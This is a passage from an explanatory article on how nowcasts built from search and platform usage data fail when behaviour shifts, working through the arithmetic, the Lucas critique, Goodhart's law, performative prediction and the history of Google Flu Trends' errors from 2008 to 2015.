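# When Forecasts Built on Search and Usage Data Fail After Behaviour Changes

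## How a usage signal is turned into an estimate, and how the link can break

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of something, such as this month's unemployment or this week's flu, before the official figure comes out. A nowcast needs data that arrive sooner than that figure, and since the mid-2000s researchers have often taken them from online services' records of their own use. A *usage signal* is a count or rate from these records, such as the number of searches for a phrase or the share of an AI model's conversations that a classifier flags. The *target* is the quantity that someone wants to estimate from the signal. The best-known example, Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, estimated flu-like illness from search queries. Such an estimate relies on a past correlation between the signal and the target rather than a direct measurement of the target. It goes wrong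 after a *behaviour shift*, when people or the platform they use start to produce the signal differently, so that the same signal no longer corresponds to the same level of the target.

Establishing the correlation between a usage signal and its target requires *reference data*, a slower and more direct measurement of the target. For flu in the United States, the reference data come from ILINet, a network of outpatient clinics that report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of clinics as about 2,800. Each week, the clinics count their patients and how many of them had influenza-like illness (ILI), which means fever with cough or sore throat. The CDC's ILI figure is the share of visits that were for ILI.

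ILINet's figures lag by only a week or two, so search data offer a modest gain in speed for flu. Other health data are much slower. Hansen (2017), in *Web data mining for public health purposes*, found that Germany assessed vaccination coverage when children started school, about five years after the event, while Denmark's register showed a vaccination as soon as a clinician entered it. A five-year delay is a serious problem if parents suddenly lose trust in a vaccine. Search data are also cheap and can cover people whom clinics never see. Hansen cites a study which found that only 45% of US adults with ILI sought care in the 2010/11 season.

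That last figure is also a reason to doubt the reference data. Clinic patients are not a random sample of the sick, and flu surveillance gives too much weight to severe cases among children and the elderly. Priedhorsky and colleagues point out that a model fitted to biased reference data will reproduce the bias.

Several steps lie between an infection and the estimate, and each can change while the disease stays the same. A person catches flu and, in about half of cases, has symptoms. Some people with symptoms search online and choose their own words, though the platform may complete the phrase or suggest another. The platform's log records these queries alongside identical ones from people who do not have flu (students, journalists, people who have just watched the news). Someone counts the queries that match a chosen list, and a statistical model converts the count into an estimate. Priedhorsky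 and colleagues treat the whole sequence as a noisy communication channel, with the true infection rate as the message. They write the output as x = u + δ + ε, where u is the number of searches prompted by infection, δ is the number made for other reasons, ε is chance variation, and only the total x can be observed.

### The arithmetic

A stripped-down version of that sum is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Suppose that a share *p* of the population has flu this week. A fraction *a* of the ill search for the chosen phrase, and so does a fraction *b* of everyone else. Counting each searcher once and ignoring chance, the share of the population that searches is

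S = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The first term plays the part of u and the second that of δ. Since S = b + p·(a − b), the signal is a straight line in p, and anyone who knew a and b could turn it round:

p = (S − b) / (a − b)

The modeller doesn't know a and b, so they fit a line, estimate = β₀ + β₁·S, to some years of weekly signals and reference figures. The early models that Hansen reviews have roughly this form. If the reference data measure p correctly, the fit gives β₁ = 1/(a − b) and β₀ = −b/(a − b). The model therefore includes the search habits of the sick and the well only as two constants, which reflect those habits during the years of the fit.

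If p = 2%, a = 30% and b = 0.5%, then S = 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0109, or 1.09%, and the fitted line correctly returns 2%. If news coverage of a flu death then doubles b to 1%, the signal rises to 0.006 + 0.0098 = 1.58%, and the old line returns (1.58 − 0.5)/29.5 = 3.66%. That is an overestimate of 83%, even though no more people are ill. Only one healthy person in 200 made a search they would not otherwise have made, but healthy people are 98% of the population, so small changes in their behaviour can have a large effect on the signal.

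If a falls, the estimate is too low. Suppose a new strain gets its own name, and a third of the ill people who would have typed the old phrase type the new one instead. With a at 20%, S drops to 0.89% and the line gives an estimate of 1.3%, which is 34% too low. Hansen reports that this happened in the 2009 pandemic, when the Google Flu Trends model did not include searches for "swine flu" and its estimates were well below the CDC's.

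The table applies the same fitted line, with a = 30% and b = 0.5% built into it, to these cases and three more.

| Situation | True p | a now | b now | Signal S | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the years of the fit | 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.09% | 2.0% | none |
| News coverage doubles b | 2% | 30% | 1% | 1.58% | 3.7% | +83% |
| The same coverage in a quiet summer | 0.2% | 30% | 1% | 1.06% | 1.9% | more than nine times too high |
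| Some of the ill use new words | 2% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.89% | 1.3% | −34% |
| Older people join the platform | 2% | 24% | 0.5% | 0.97% | 1.6% | −20% |
| Severe season, habits unchanged | 6% | 30% | 0.5% | 2.27% | 6.0% | none |

The summer row looks odd until one writes out the error. If a changes by Δa and b by Δb, then

estimate − p = [p·Δa + (1 − p)·Δb] / (a − b)

A change in a produces an error proportional to p, so the estimate is 34% too low whether p is high or low. A change in b adds nearly the same number of percentage points whatever p is (here about 1.7). That error is tolerable at the peak of an epidemic but ruins the estimate when hardly anyone is ill, which is also when an early warning would be most useful.

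The denominator also matters, because the closer a is to b, the more the formula magnifies any drift. A good query is therefore one that sick people use and well people don't. Early researchers tried to lower b by hand. Hansen describes a 2006 paper by Gunther Eysenbach on the Canadian flu season. Eysenbach had no access to search logs, so he bought a Google advertisement that appeared on searches for "flu" or "flu symptoms" and opened with the question "Do you have the flu?". He counted clicks, which probably excluded most people who were only curious, and the clicks correlated strongly with flu cases in the following week. Polgreen and colleagues had Yahoo's logs and dropped queries that contained words such as "avian", "pandemic" or "vaccine".

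In the extreme case, a equals b and the signal carries no information about illness. Such a query can still fit the reference data very well. Searches about basketball rise and fall with the flu season because the sport is played in winter, so b and p both follow the calendar. Priedhorsky and colleagues propose a measure of this danger, *deceptiveness*, which is the fraction of a signal's value that is noise. In the example above, it is 0.49/1.09, or 45%, before the news coverage and 62% after it. The researchers concede that nobody can observe deceptiveness, because it depends on why people searched and the log records only that they searched.

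The same limit applies to a sudden jump in the signal. A reading of 1.58% could be explained by an outbreak (p = 3.66%, habits unchanged), a wave of curiosity among the healthy (b = 1%), or a greater readiness to search among the ill (a = 54.5%). Choosing between these explanations takes information from outside the signal, because there is one equation with three unknowns. Two changes can also cancel. If b doubled while a fell to 5.5%, S would stay at 1.09% and the estimate would be right by chance, even though both of the model's constants were wrong.

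### New inputs or a new relation

The last row of the table, for contrast, shows a severe season. The signal may rise above any value in the years used for the fit, but its relation to illness is unchanged, so the fitted line still gives the right estimate. (The danger in that case is extrapolation, since real relations are rarely linear over an unlimited range.) After the news coverage, the relation itself has changed: a signal of 1.58% used to correspond to 3.66% of people being ill, and now corresponds to 2%. Machine-learning researchers call this *concept drift*. Priedhorsky and colleagues divide it into *encoding drift* and *sample bias drift*. Encoding drift is a change in the number of searches per infection, in effect a change in *a*. Sample bias drift is a change in the searches unrelated to infection, the *b* term, and they call it perhaps the most pernicious problem for internet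 surveillance.

Whether an event changes the mix of inputs or the relation can depend on how finely the modeller divides the data. Suppose that 40% of ill young people and 20% of ill older people search, that the two groups are equally likely to be ill, and that each initially makes up half of the platform's users. The average a is then 30%. If older people come to make up 80% of users, the average falls to 24% and the estimate is 20% too low, although nobody has changed their habits. This is a change of relation in the total count, but with separate counts for the two age groups it would be only a change of mix, which the modeller could correct by reweighting.

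A skew that doesn't change does little harm. If a platform's users have always been younger than the country's population, the fitted constants correct for the difference.

### Where behaviour shifts come from

The most commonly suspected cause is *public attention*. Priedhorsky and colleagues use the name "Oprah Effect", after the television presenter Oprah Winfrey, for a burst of online activity that follows media coverage of an outbreak rather than the outbreak itself. Eysenbach had already warned of an "epidemic of fear" in 2006. The b term can be large. People requested the English Wikipedia article on rabies 1.6 million times in 2013, a year with two US cases. Attention can also rise without a scare. US search volume for "flu" fails to track ILI early in the season, which Priedhorsky and colleagues tentatively attribute to publicity for vaccination.

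Public attention can also change the reference data, so a gap between the signal and the reference data does not always come from an error in the signal. Some scholars believe that after Angelina Jolie wrote about her preventive mastectomy, a different population of women began to seek genetic tests for breast cancer risk. Worried people may also visit a clinic for a cold they would otherwise have waited out at home.

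The error in the age example above came from a *changed user population*. Rapid growth of an online service has a similar effect. More of the people who fall ill use the service, so the number of recorded traces per infection rises even if the disease has not changed. Dividing by the total number of users or queries removes part of this increase, but not the part caused by newcomers who search differently.

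The link can also break through *redesign by the platform*. Search engines suggest queries based partly on what other people have been typing. Priedhorsky and colleagues describe the resulting feedback, in which more searches for flu lead to more suggestions to search for flu, which lead to more searches. A suggestion can prompt a sick person to search again, which raises a, or prompt a healthy person who was looking for something else to search for flu, which raises b. The engineers are trying to improve the product and may not know that anyone is using its logs to estimate flu.

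*Deliberate manipulation* happens only when someone cares what the estimate is. Political campaigns and companies that knew journalists were watching Twitter have worked to make their candidate or product trend there. People have little to gain from distorting flu searches, so manipulation matters less for disease estimates than for estimates of elections, share prices or anything else that can bring someone money or power. It becomes more tempting as people come to trust an estimate.

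The four can interact. For example, a frightening news story prompts healthy people to search, the suggestion system responds to the surge, and the previous year's redesign determines how much the system amplifies it.

### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists faced a version of this problem decades before search engines. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised how governments used large statistical models of the economy. Economists estimated a model's parameters from past data, then held them fixed while simulating different policies. Lucas argued that the parameters summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect policy to be. When the policy changes, the parameters change too, so the simulation no longer describes the economy.

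One of his examples, the apparent trade-off between inflation and output, has the same structure as the flu formula. In a simplified form of his model, output exceeds its trend by some multiple of the gap between actual and expected inflation. If the multiple is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, a year of 4% inflation goes with output 1% above trend. An economist who plots years with that expectation will find a stable line. A government that relies on the line and holds inflation at 4% gets the extra output only until people come to expect 4%, when the gap closes and output returns to trend. Expected inflation was an unseen part of the line's intercept, as b is in the flu model.

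Lucas thought his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because working forecasters already refitted their equations often and shifted the intercepts when recent errors all ran in the same direction. He was mainly criticising the use of such models to compare policies. Nowcasting is about as short-term as forecasting gets, so by his reasoning the critique should matter less for nowcasts. That is fair for slow drift, but he also noted that some changes make parameters jump at once, and a news story that doubles b within days is surely one of those changes.

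Goodhart's law began as a narrow observation about measures of the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks wanted one such measure to guide policy, and each tended to pick the one with the most stable past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash might have upset any of them, but the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, he proposed as a law that a past statistical pattern is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on some limited observation, without Lucas's deeper analysis. For the wording he refers readers to the 1984 reprint of his paper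 on Britain's troubled experience with monetary control, *Problems of Monetary Management*.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (Her "target" is a goal that someone has to meet, not a quantity to estimate.) People often cite the law for any proxy that fails, but it applies only when somebody is using the measure to control something, which gives others a reason to move it. It therefore describes deliberate manipulation well, but not the flu example, where the relation broke even though nobody gained anything from a higher search count.

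### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast can itself change behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this point in 1928. He argued that an economic forecast with enough authority will change what people do and therefore the outcome, which he took to rule out economic forecasting by statistical means alone. The change in behaviour can make the forecast come true, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and gets the click. It can also make the forecast wrong, as when a navigation service reports a clear road and drivers fill it.

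In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had been too pessimistic about published forecasts. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, y = R(ŷ), with both between 0 and 1, the graph of R must cross the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes. In a made-up flu season, 4% of people would fall ill if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast prompts enough hand-washing and vaccination to prevent half a percentage point of illness, so R(ŷ) = 4% − 0.5·ŷ. A published forecast of 4% would be wrong because only 2% would then fall ill, but a forecast of about 2.67% would be correct.

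Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the modern theory in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. It replaces the single forecast with a machine-learning model and lets the whole distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. This matters for usage signals because a published estimate can change the inputs as well as the outcome. A flu estimate that makes headlines may prompt healthy people to search without affecting the illness itself, which raises b for the following week's estimate. In the running example, suppose that every percentage point of published overestimate adds *k* points to b a week later. Each week's error is then about 3.3·k times the one before. At k = 0.1 the error shrinks by two thirds every week, while above roughly k = 0.3 it grows.

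A common answer to drift is to refit the model on new data, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a condition under which this works in the performative case. They call a model *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data that its own release produced gives the same model. Repeated refitting converges to such a model if the data do not respond too strongly to it, specifically if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the model's loss curves around its best parameters, and β how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data. A stable model is not necessarily a good one. They compare it to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it, even though another model might have had smaller errors after its own release.

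Performative prediction covers only the shifts that a model's own deployment causes, so it excludes those caused by news stories and redesigns that would have happened anyway. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, defines it this way and warns against treating it as Goodhart's law under a new name. Within that scope, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, and efficiently so, however the predictions influence the data, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the made-up flu season, for example, the forecast of 2.67% comes true, but more people fall ill than if the forecaster had published 4% and been wrong.

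## The record of Google Flu Trends, 2008 to 2015

Google Flu Trends (GFT) opened to the public on 11 November 2008. Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008), a blog post published the next day, presented it as a use of search for the public good. GFT published new estimates every day. Its best-known errors were in its US estimates.

### Fifty million queries and one equation

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes how five researchers at Google and one at the CDC built the first model. They counted each of the 50 million most common US search queries from 2003 to 2008 by week and by state. A query meant an exact string, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" had separate counts. They then divided each count by the total number of searches in the same state and week to get the query's share of searches.

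The team tested each of the 50 million queries separately, without telling the system which ones related to flu. For each query in each of nine US regions, they fitted a model that predicted the CDC's ILI figures from the query's share of searches, which made 450 million models. Each region had 128 weeks of data, all from flu seasons, because the CDC published no regional figures for the rest of the year. They fitted each model on 96 weeks and measured its correlation with the ILI figures in the other 32, and did this four times so that every week was held out once. This gave each query 36 correlations, which they rescaled with a standard transformation and averaged into a single score.

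They then ranked the queries by score and added together the top two, the top three and so on. The top 45 gave the best fit to weeks outside the fitting data. All 45 were connected with flu, though often loosely. Eleven concerned complications such as pneumonia, eight concerned cold and flu remedies, and only four were terms for influenza itself. Of the next 55 queries, 19 were unrelated to flu, including searches about high school basketball. Accuracy fell steeply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The unrelated queries ranked too low to be included, so nobody had to remove them by hand, but some only narrowly missed inclusion.

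The equation in *Nature* that links the chosen queries to illness is

logit(I(t)) = α·logit(Q(t)) + ε

Here I(t) is the percentage of doctor visits in week t that were for ILI, Q(t) is the 45 queries' combined share of all searches, α is the coefficient to be fitted and ε is the error. The logit of a share p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

The equation as printed has no constant term, which would force a 50% share of searches to correspond to 50% of visits. This is probably an omission. In the version Google published, Ginsberg and colleagues write logit(P) = β₀ + β₁·logit(Q) + ε, where P is the percentage of visits. *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), written with members of the Flu Trends team, also includes a constant. For percentages this small, odds and shares are nearly equal, so the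 estimate is roughly proportional to Q raised to the power β₁. If β₁ is 1, doubling the share of flu searches doubles the estimate, no matter who is searching.

The team fitted the final model to the 128 weeks of data from all nine regions (1,152 data points), estimating one coefficient for the whole country. The mean correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.90. The team then tested the model on another 42 weeks per region, from March 2007 to May 2008, which it had not used in any earlier step. The mean correlation for those weeks was 0.97, and no region was below 0.92.

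The model did well in this test, which was a fair one but covered little more than one ordinary winter. The 1,152 points provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would, because they come from nine regions over the same four winters. With 50 million candidates, some queries will match four winters by luck. Requiring a good fit in every region helps, but less than requiring one in nine independent countries would. Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that is always half the true figure has a perfect correlation of 1.

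The team also tested the model during the 2007–08 season, sending the CDC weekly estimates from preliminary versions one to two weeks before the official reports came out. On 3 March 2008 the estimates indicated that flu in the mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, which the CDC's data later confirmed.

Ginsberg and colleagues warned that the system could not replace traditional surveillance, that panic among healthy people might inflate its estimates in a pandemic, and that even the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alert. Soon after the launch, a *New York Times* story about GFT mentioned one of the queries in the model, and searches for it rose immediately, according to *Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 paper by Copeland, Romano and colleagues on the Google team. Google kept the list of queries secret to prevent such increases. It also ran "spike detectors", which compared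 each query's latest count with its past variation and removed sudden surges.

### The spring wave of 2009

In late April 2009, health officials detected a new strain of H1N1 influenza, soon known as swine flu, in an outbreak in Queens, New York. Medical visits for influenza-like illness jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May. But from May to August, Google Flu Trends' national estimates stayed below the normal level for the time of year.

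Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much the model had missed. For each week of the wave, they estimated what percentage of visits would have been for ILI without an epidemic, subtracted this from the actual percentage, and added up the differences. ILINet recorded 10.3 percentage points of excess illness nationally and GFT 0.3, or 3% as much. They repeated the comparison for the mid-Atlantic states and for New York City, where the reference data came from hospital emergency departments. The table also includes retrospective estimates for the same wave from Google's revised model.

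| Spring 2009 | Recorded peak | Original model's peak | Revised model's peak | Share of excess illness, original | Share of excess illness, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3% | 94% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 2% | 71% |
| New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2% | 28% |

New York City was having its worst epidemic of the decade. The original model produced no separate estimate for the city, so the last row uses its figures for New York State, which makes the comparison a little unfair. The mid-Atlantic row does not have this problem.

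Google's engineers later described this episode as "slightly underestimating" swine flu. The national shortfall was only a little over one percentage point at the peak, because few people go to the doctor with flu in May, but it amounted to nearly the whole epidemic. Olson and colleagues call this a serious shortcoming, since health officials most need accurate data at the start of a pandemic.

### The September 2009 revision

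Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by Google and the CDC, describes the change. The engineers kept most of the method but added ILINet data from 29 March to 13 September 2009 and considered rarer queries. The new model used about 160 queries, up from about 40, but their combined search volume was only a quarter of the old set's. Eleven queries appeared in both models.

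Searches about complications of flu, including the common misspelling "pnumonia", made up 42% of the old model's search volume and 6% of the new model's. The share from searches about flu symptoms, whether general ("early signs of the flu") or specific ("fever"), rose from 8% to 69%. The word "flu" appeared in 14% of the old queries and 72% of the new ones.

The models that Cook and colleagues built from single queries show the reason for this shift. The model for "symptoms of flu" tracked ILINet through the pandemic as it had before. The models for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had tracked it equally well in earlier seasons but now gave estimates that were much too low, because people were searching less for complications than the number of ILI visits would have implied. Searches for "swine flu" were popular, but the engineers' method could not have chosen them because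 they had no correlation with flu in earlier years. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people may describe flu differently in summer, and that in the first weeks patients with mild illness went to the doctor more readily, which would have raised the ILINet figure itself.

Their main comparison covers the first wave, from late March to early August 2009, when the original model's correlation with ILINet was 0.29 and the revised model's was 0.95. But the data used to fit the revised model included that whole wave, so the 0.95 measures fit and gives no evidence of how the model would have performed after an unexpected change.

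They also concluded that the original model performed well in the second wave, from August to December. Its correlation was high, at 0.92, but its root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 in the first wave. Visits for influenza-like illness peaked at 7.7% that autumn. A health department still relying on the old model would have seen when visits rose and fell but misjudged their level.

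A correlation can also depend heavily on which weeks are included. For roughly the same spring wave, Cook and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29, while Olson and colleagues found an R² (the square of the correlation) of 0.91, which means a correlation of about 0.95. Most of the difference is probably because Cook and colleagues left out the two weeks around the start of May, when media attention was enormous, and those weeks included the spike in doctor visits. Neither figure shows that the model missed 97% of the excess illness.

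The fairest test of the revised model was the autumn, when it was producing new estimates each week. Nationally, its estimates had an R² of 0.98, peaked in the same week as ILINet's (at 7.1%, against ILINet's 7.7%) and captured 74% of the excess illness. In New York City it put the peak three weeks too early. This was still GFT's best prospective performance, meaning accuracy on data that did not exist when the engineers built the model. However, they had just trained it on five months of data from the same pandemic.

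### Too high for two years

Accounts differ on how often Google updated the model. Cook and colleagues state that Google updated it every year, as does the Google engineer Christian Stefansen (2014) in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*. Copeland and colleagues, among them Stefansen, state that Google had updated it only once since the launch, in 2009. They say the team evaluated the model after every season but left it unchanged because it was performing well. Their account is the most specific of Google's, and it fits the revision dates of 2009, August 2013 and August 2014 that Kandula and Shaman (2019) give in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. If their account is right, the 2009 US model ran for almost four years without recalibration.

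For a while this seemed to do no harm. National R² was 0.95 in 2010–11 and 0.88 in 2011–12, although it fell to 0.37 in the mid-Atlantic states in 2011–12. Copeland and colleagues put the mean absolute error from the launch until the 2012–13 season at 0.30 percentage points. The largest national error they report for those years was in the week of 1 January 2012, when GFT estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%.

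That is an error of only 1.1 percentage points, but an overestimate of about 65%. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues argue in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that Google's habit of measuring errors in percentage points hid the problem, because 2011–12 was a mild season in which every figure was low. They instead count the weeks in which GFT's estimate was higher than the CDC's figure, which was 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. A model equally likely to overestimate or underestimate would have been too high in about 54.

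Google kept the query list secret, which makes it hard to see what inflated the estimates, but Lampos and colleagues had access to Google's query data and rebuilt a model of the GFT type. Its estimates differ from those the live service published, but they were also far too high in 2011–12. Over 21 weeks of that season, the query "rsv", for respiratory syncytial virus, a different winter infection, contributed 24.5% of the model's signal, and "flu symptoms" contributed 17.5%. The rest of the top five were a prescription cough medicine, "symptoms of pneumonia" and "upper respiratory infection". GFT's design added all the queries into one sum before fitting, so it could not give a misleading query less weight than its share of the search volume.

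The 2012–13 season then came early and was moderately severe. Copeland and colleagues give the figures for five weeks around the peak:

| Week starting | CDC | GFT | GFT too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 30% |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 85% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 133% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 134% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 123% |

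The size of GFT's error made the news, but getting the trend wrong seems at least as bad. Doctor visits for ILI fell sharply after Christmas, while GFT's estimate kept rising for three more weeks. Anyone using it in mid-January to decide where to send vaccine would have thought the epidemic was still growing.

Olson and colleagues found that, over the whole season, GFT's national estimate of excess illness was 2.68 times ILINet's, and its peak was 10.6% against ILINet's 6.1%. In the mid-Atlantic states, GFT's excess was 2.08 times as large as ILINet's, and its peak was 13.0% against 5.7%. In New York City, the excess was 2.96 times as large, and the peak was 12.7% against 5.9%. GFT also crossed the threshold for the start of an epidemic eight weeks too early nationally and eleven weeks too early in New York City. By GFT's estimates, this was easily the worst flu season in more than a decade,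 but in the CDC's data it was about as severe as 2003–04.

The correlations were again very high, with an R² of 0.90 nationally and 0.94 in New York City, even though the estimates were more than double the true values. In 2009, R² had also been high while the estimates were almost flat. Olson and colleagues therefore recommend judging such a system by how accurately it estimates when an epidemic starts and peaks, and how large it is in total.

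They also compared each model's fit to past data with its later performance. Nationally, the original model's R² fell from 0.91 in the years used for fitting to 0.64 afterwards, and the revised model's fell from 0.94 to 0.73. In New York City, the original model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03, while the revised model's rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

Google attributed the 2012–13 failure to heavy news coverage that led healthy people to search for flu, an explanation that Lazer and colleagues dispute. The spike detectors did not help because the engineers had designed them for the three-to-seven-day surges seen with earlier news stories, and this time search volume stayed high all season.

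### The 2013 revision

Copeland and colleagues announced two remedies. One was to measure flu news coverage independently and reduce the influence of certain queries when coverage was heavy. The other was to replace the single sum with an elastic net, a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and sets most weights to zero.

They also reran the five bad weeks with several alternative models. For the week of 13 January, when the CDC's figure was 4.52% and the live model's 10.56%, the elastic net gave 5.82%. The old model, retrained on data up to 2012, gave 8.21%. Retraining alone would have removed about 40% of that week's error and left an estimate that was still 82% too high. Lampos and colleagues got a much better result from their rebuilt model, which they refitted before each season. Its average error in 2012–13 was 9.5%, and 16% in the peak weeks. The two teams used different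 query data, so it remains uncertain how much of the failure yearly updates would have prevented.

It is also unclear which model Google put into service. *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* (Weiss, 2013) quotes the company's announcement of 29 October 2013, in which Stefansen wrote that the team had used the 2012–13 peak to improve the model and would apply the update to estimates from 1 August. He added that Google was still exploring how to make the model resilient to news coverage. A year later he described the 2013–14 model as retrained but "still using the original method", which would rule out the elastic net. Lazer and colleagues accepted the Copeland paper's account and assumed that Google had made both changes.

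Whatever the change was, it lowered the estimates by about 12% in the six weeks for which Lazer and colleagues had figures from both models. In the 2013–14 season GFT was too high in 23 of 31 weeks (74%), compared with 93% of weeks before, and its peak was still about 30% above the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues point out that lowering every estimate can produce this kind of improvement even if the model represents the relation between searches and illness no better than before. One season of data was not enough to show whether the model had become better at this or its estimates were just lower.

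They also had trouble establishing what the models had estimated. For 6 October 2013, GFT's main download page gave 1.405%, close to the CDC's 1.27%, but a file of past estimates that Google attributed to the same model gave 0.328%. Another file, labelled as the 2009 model applied to earlier years, contained the original 2008 model's estimates, so anyone using it to evaluate the 2009 model would have evaluated the wrong one. They could prove the mislabelling only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the website. They tried to reach someone at Google about the files but failed.

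### The last model and the closure

By October 2014 GFT covered 29 countries. That month Stefansen announced a new US model that used the CDC's figures throughout the flu season. All earlier models had used official data only for training and then ran uncorrected through the winter.

The version of Google Flu Trends used in 2014–15 lasted one season. Kandula and Shaman compared its estimates for the United States and ten regions with the CDC's final figures and found no marked improvement over earlier seasons. The root mean squared error was 0.58 percentage points in 2014–15, compared with 0.54 in 2013–14, 2.4 in 2012–13 and 0.59 in 2011–12.

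Kandula and Shaman nevertheless think that critics judged GFT too harshly. The CDC's own first figure for a week is provisional because some clinics report late, and officials have to act on it before it is corrected. Excluding 2012–13, GFT's mean squared error was about two and a half times that of the CDC's first release, which appeared about a week after GFT's estimate. That is respectable for a free supplement to official surveillance, which is all Google had claimed GFT to be. But the argument works best for ordinary winters. A faster estimate is most useful when flu or the public's response to it is unusual, and GFT's two worst failures came at such times, in the spring of 2009 and in 2012–13.

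Google closed the public service in August 2015. It wrote in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would stop maintaining its own website and supply the search data directly to infectious disease institutions, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC, so that they could build their own models. It left the historical estimates online. The announcement did not mention the errors, and Kandula and Shaman (2019) noted that Google had never given a reason for ending the service.

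## Failures and successes with other search and platform data

Google kept the queries behind GFT secret, but anyone can try to build a similar estimate from Google Trends, a free tool launched in 2006. The user enters a search term or a broader topic, a region and a period. The tool returns a series scaled from 0 to 100, with 100 marking the point when the term had its largest share of all searches. Researchers have compared such series with official figures on many diseases, and also with vaccinations, elections and share prices.

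### US flu searches in the first year of COVID-19

Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, studied US searches on the topic of influenza from 21 January 2020, when the CDC confirmed the country's first COVID-19 case, to 20 January 2021. They predicted that year's searches with a seasonal time-series model fitted to the previous four years. Actual searches were above the model's 95% range in 6 of the 52 weeks, all within the first 13. Over the whole year, actual and predicted searches differed by an average of 12.9 points on the 100-point scale, or 48%.

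They repeated the analysis for four large states, and for searches on symptoms that flu shares with COVID-19, such as cough and fever.

| Area | Weeks outside the predicted range, flu | Weeks outside the predicted range, shared symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| California | 7 | 4 |
| Florida | 10 | 9 |
| New York | 21 | 18 |
| Texas | 5 | 21 |

A real flu epidemic could also have produced this excess, so the correlations are better evidence. The correlation between flu searches and the CDC's ILI figures fell from 0.902 in the year before COVID-19 to 0.643 in the year after it emerged. The correlation with the share of news stories that mentioned flu changed little, rising from 0.707 to 0.746. After COVID-19 emerged, flu searches therefore followed the news more closely than they followed illness, a reversal of the year before.

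Cai and Sousa-Pinto think media coverage is a possible cause, and the data don't support a much stronger claim. The reference data also changed that year. A COVID-19 patient with fever and a cough fits the definition of ILI until a test shows another cause, and many people stayed away from clinics. Some of the fall in correlation is probably due to changes in the clinic figures rather than in the searches.

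### Swine flu in Egypt and flu in South Korea

In Egypt, the errors went in both directions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Research of the Correlation between the H1N1 Morbidity Data and Google Trends*, tried GFT's approach there, using the weekly H1N1 cases that the World Health Organization published from 2009 to 2013. They started with 50 queries in English and Arabic and kept the eight that together correlated best with cases two weeks later.

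Searches for Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, first peaked at the end of April 2009, when the outbreak in Mexico was in the news but Egypt had hardly any cases. The model later estimated a negative number of cases for September 2009 and a surge for March 2010 that did not happen. When infections rose quickly at the beginning of 2011, the model missed the epidemic because the volume of all eight queries had dropped almost to zero, where it stayed for the next two years.

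The model's correlation with cases was 0.76 over the five years as a whole, but year by year it was 0.83, 0.77, −0.76, −0.37 and −0.29. Even the two high correlations overstate how well the model could predict cases, because Li and colleagues had chosen the queries by their fit to the whole period.

In the notation used earlier, healthy people's searches (*b*) jumped in 2009 and sick people's searches (*a*) had collapsed by 2011. Li and colleagues suggest that Egyptians had lost interest in H1N1 and already knew its symptoms. That is plausible, but Google Trends may have exaggerated the collapse. It scales a series to its highest point and reports rare searches as zero, so a panic in the first year can make later search activity look negligible.

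South Korea's data show how quickly individual words can gain and lose their value. Cho, Sohn and colleagues (2013), in *Correlation between National Influenza Surveillance Data and Google Trends in South Korea*, compared 12 Korean queries with ILI reports from 850 clinics over five seasons. These are the correlations for five of the queries in the last four:

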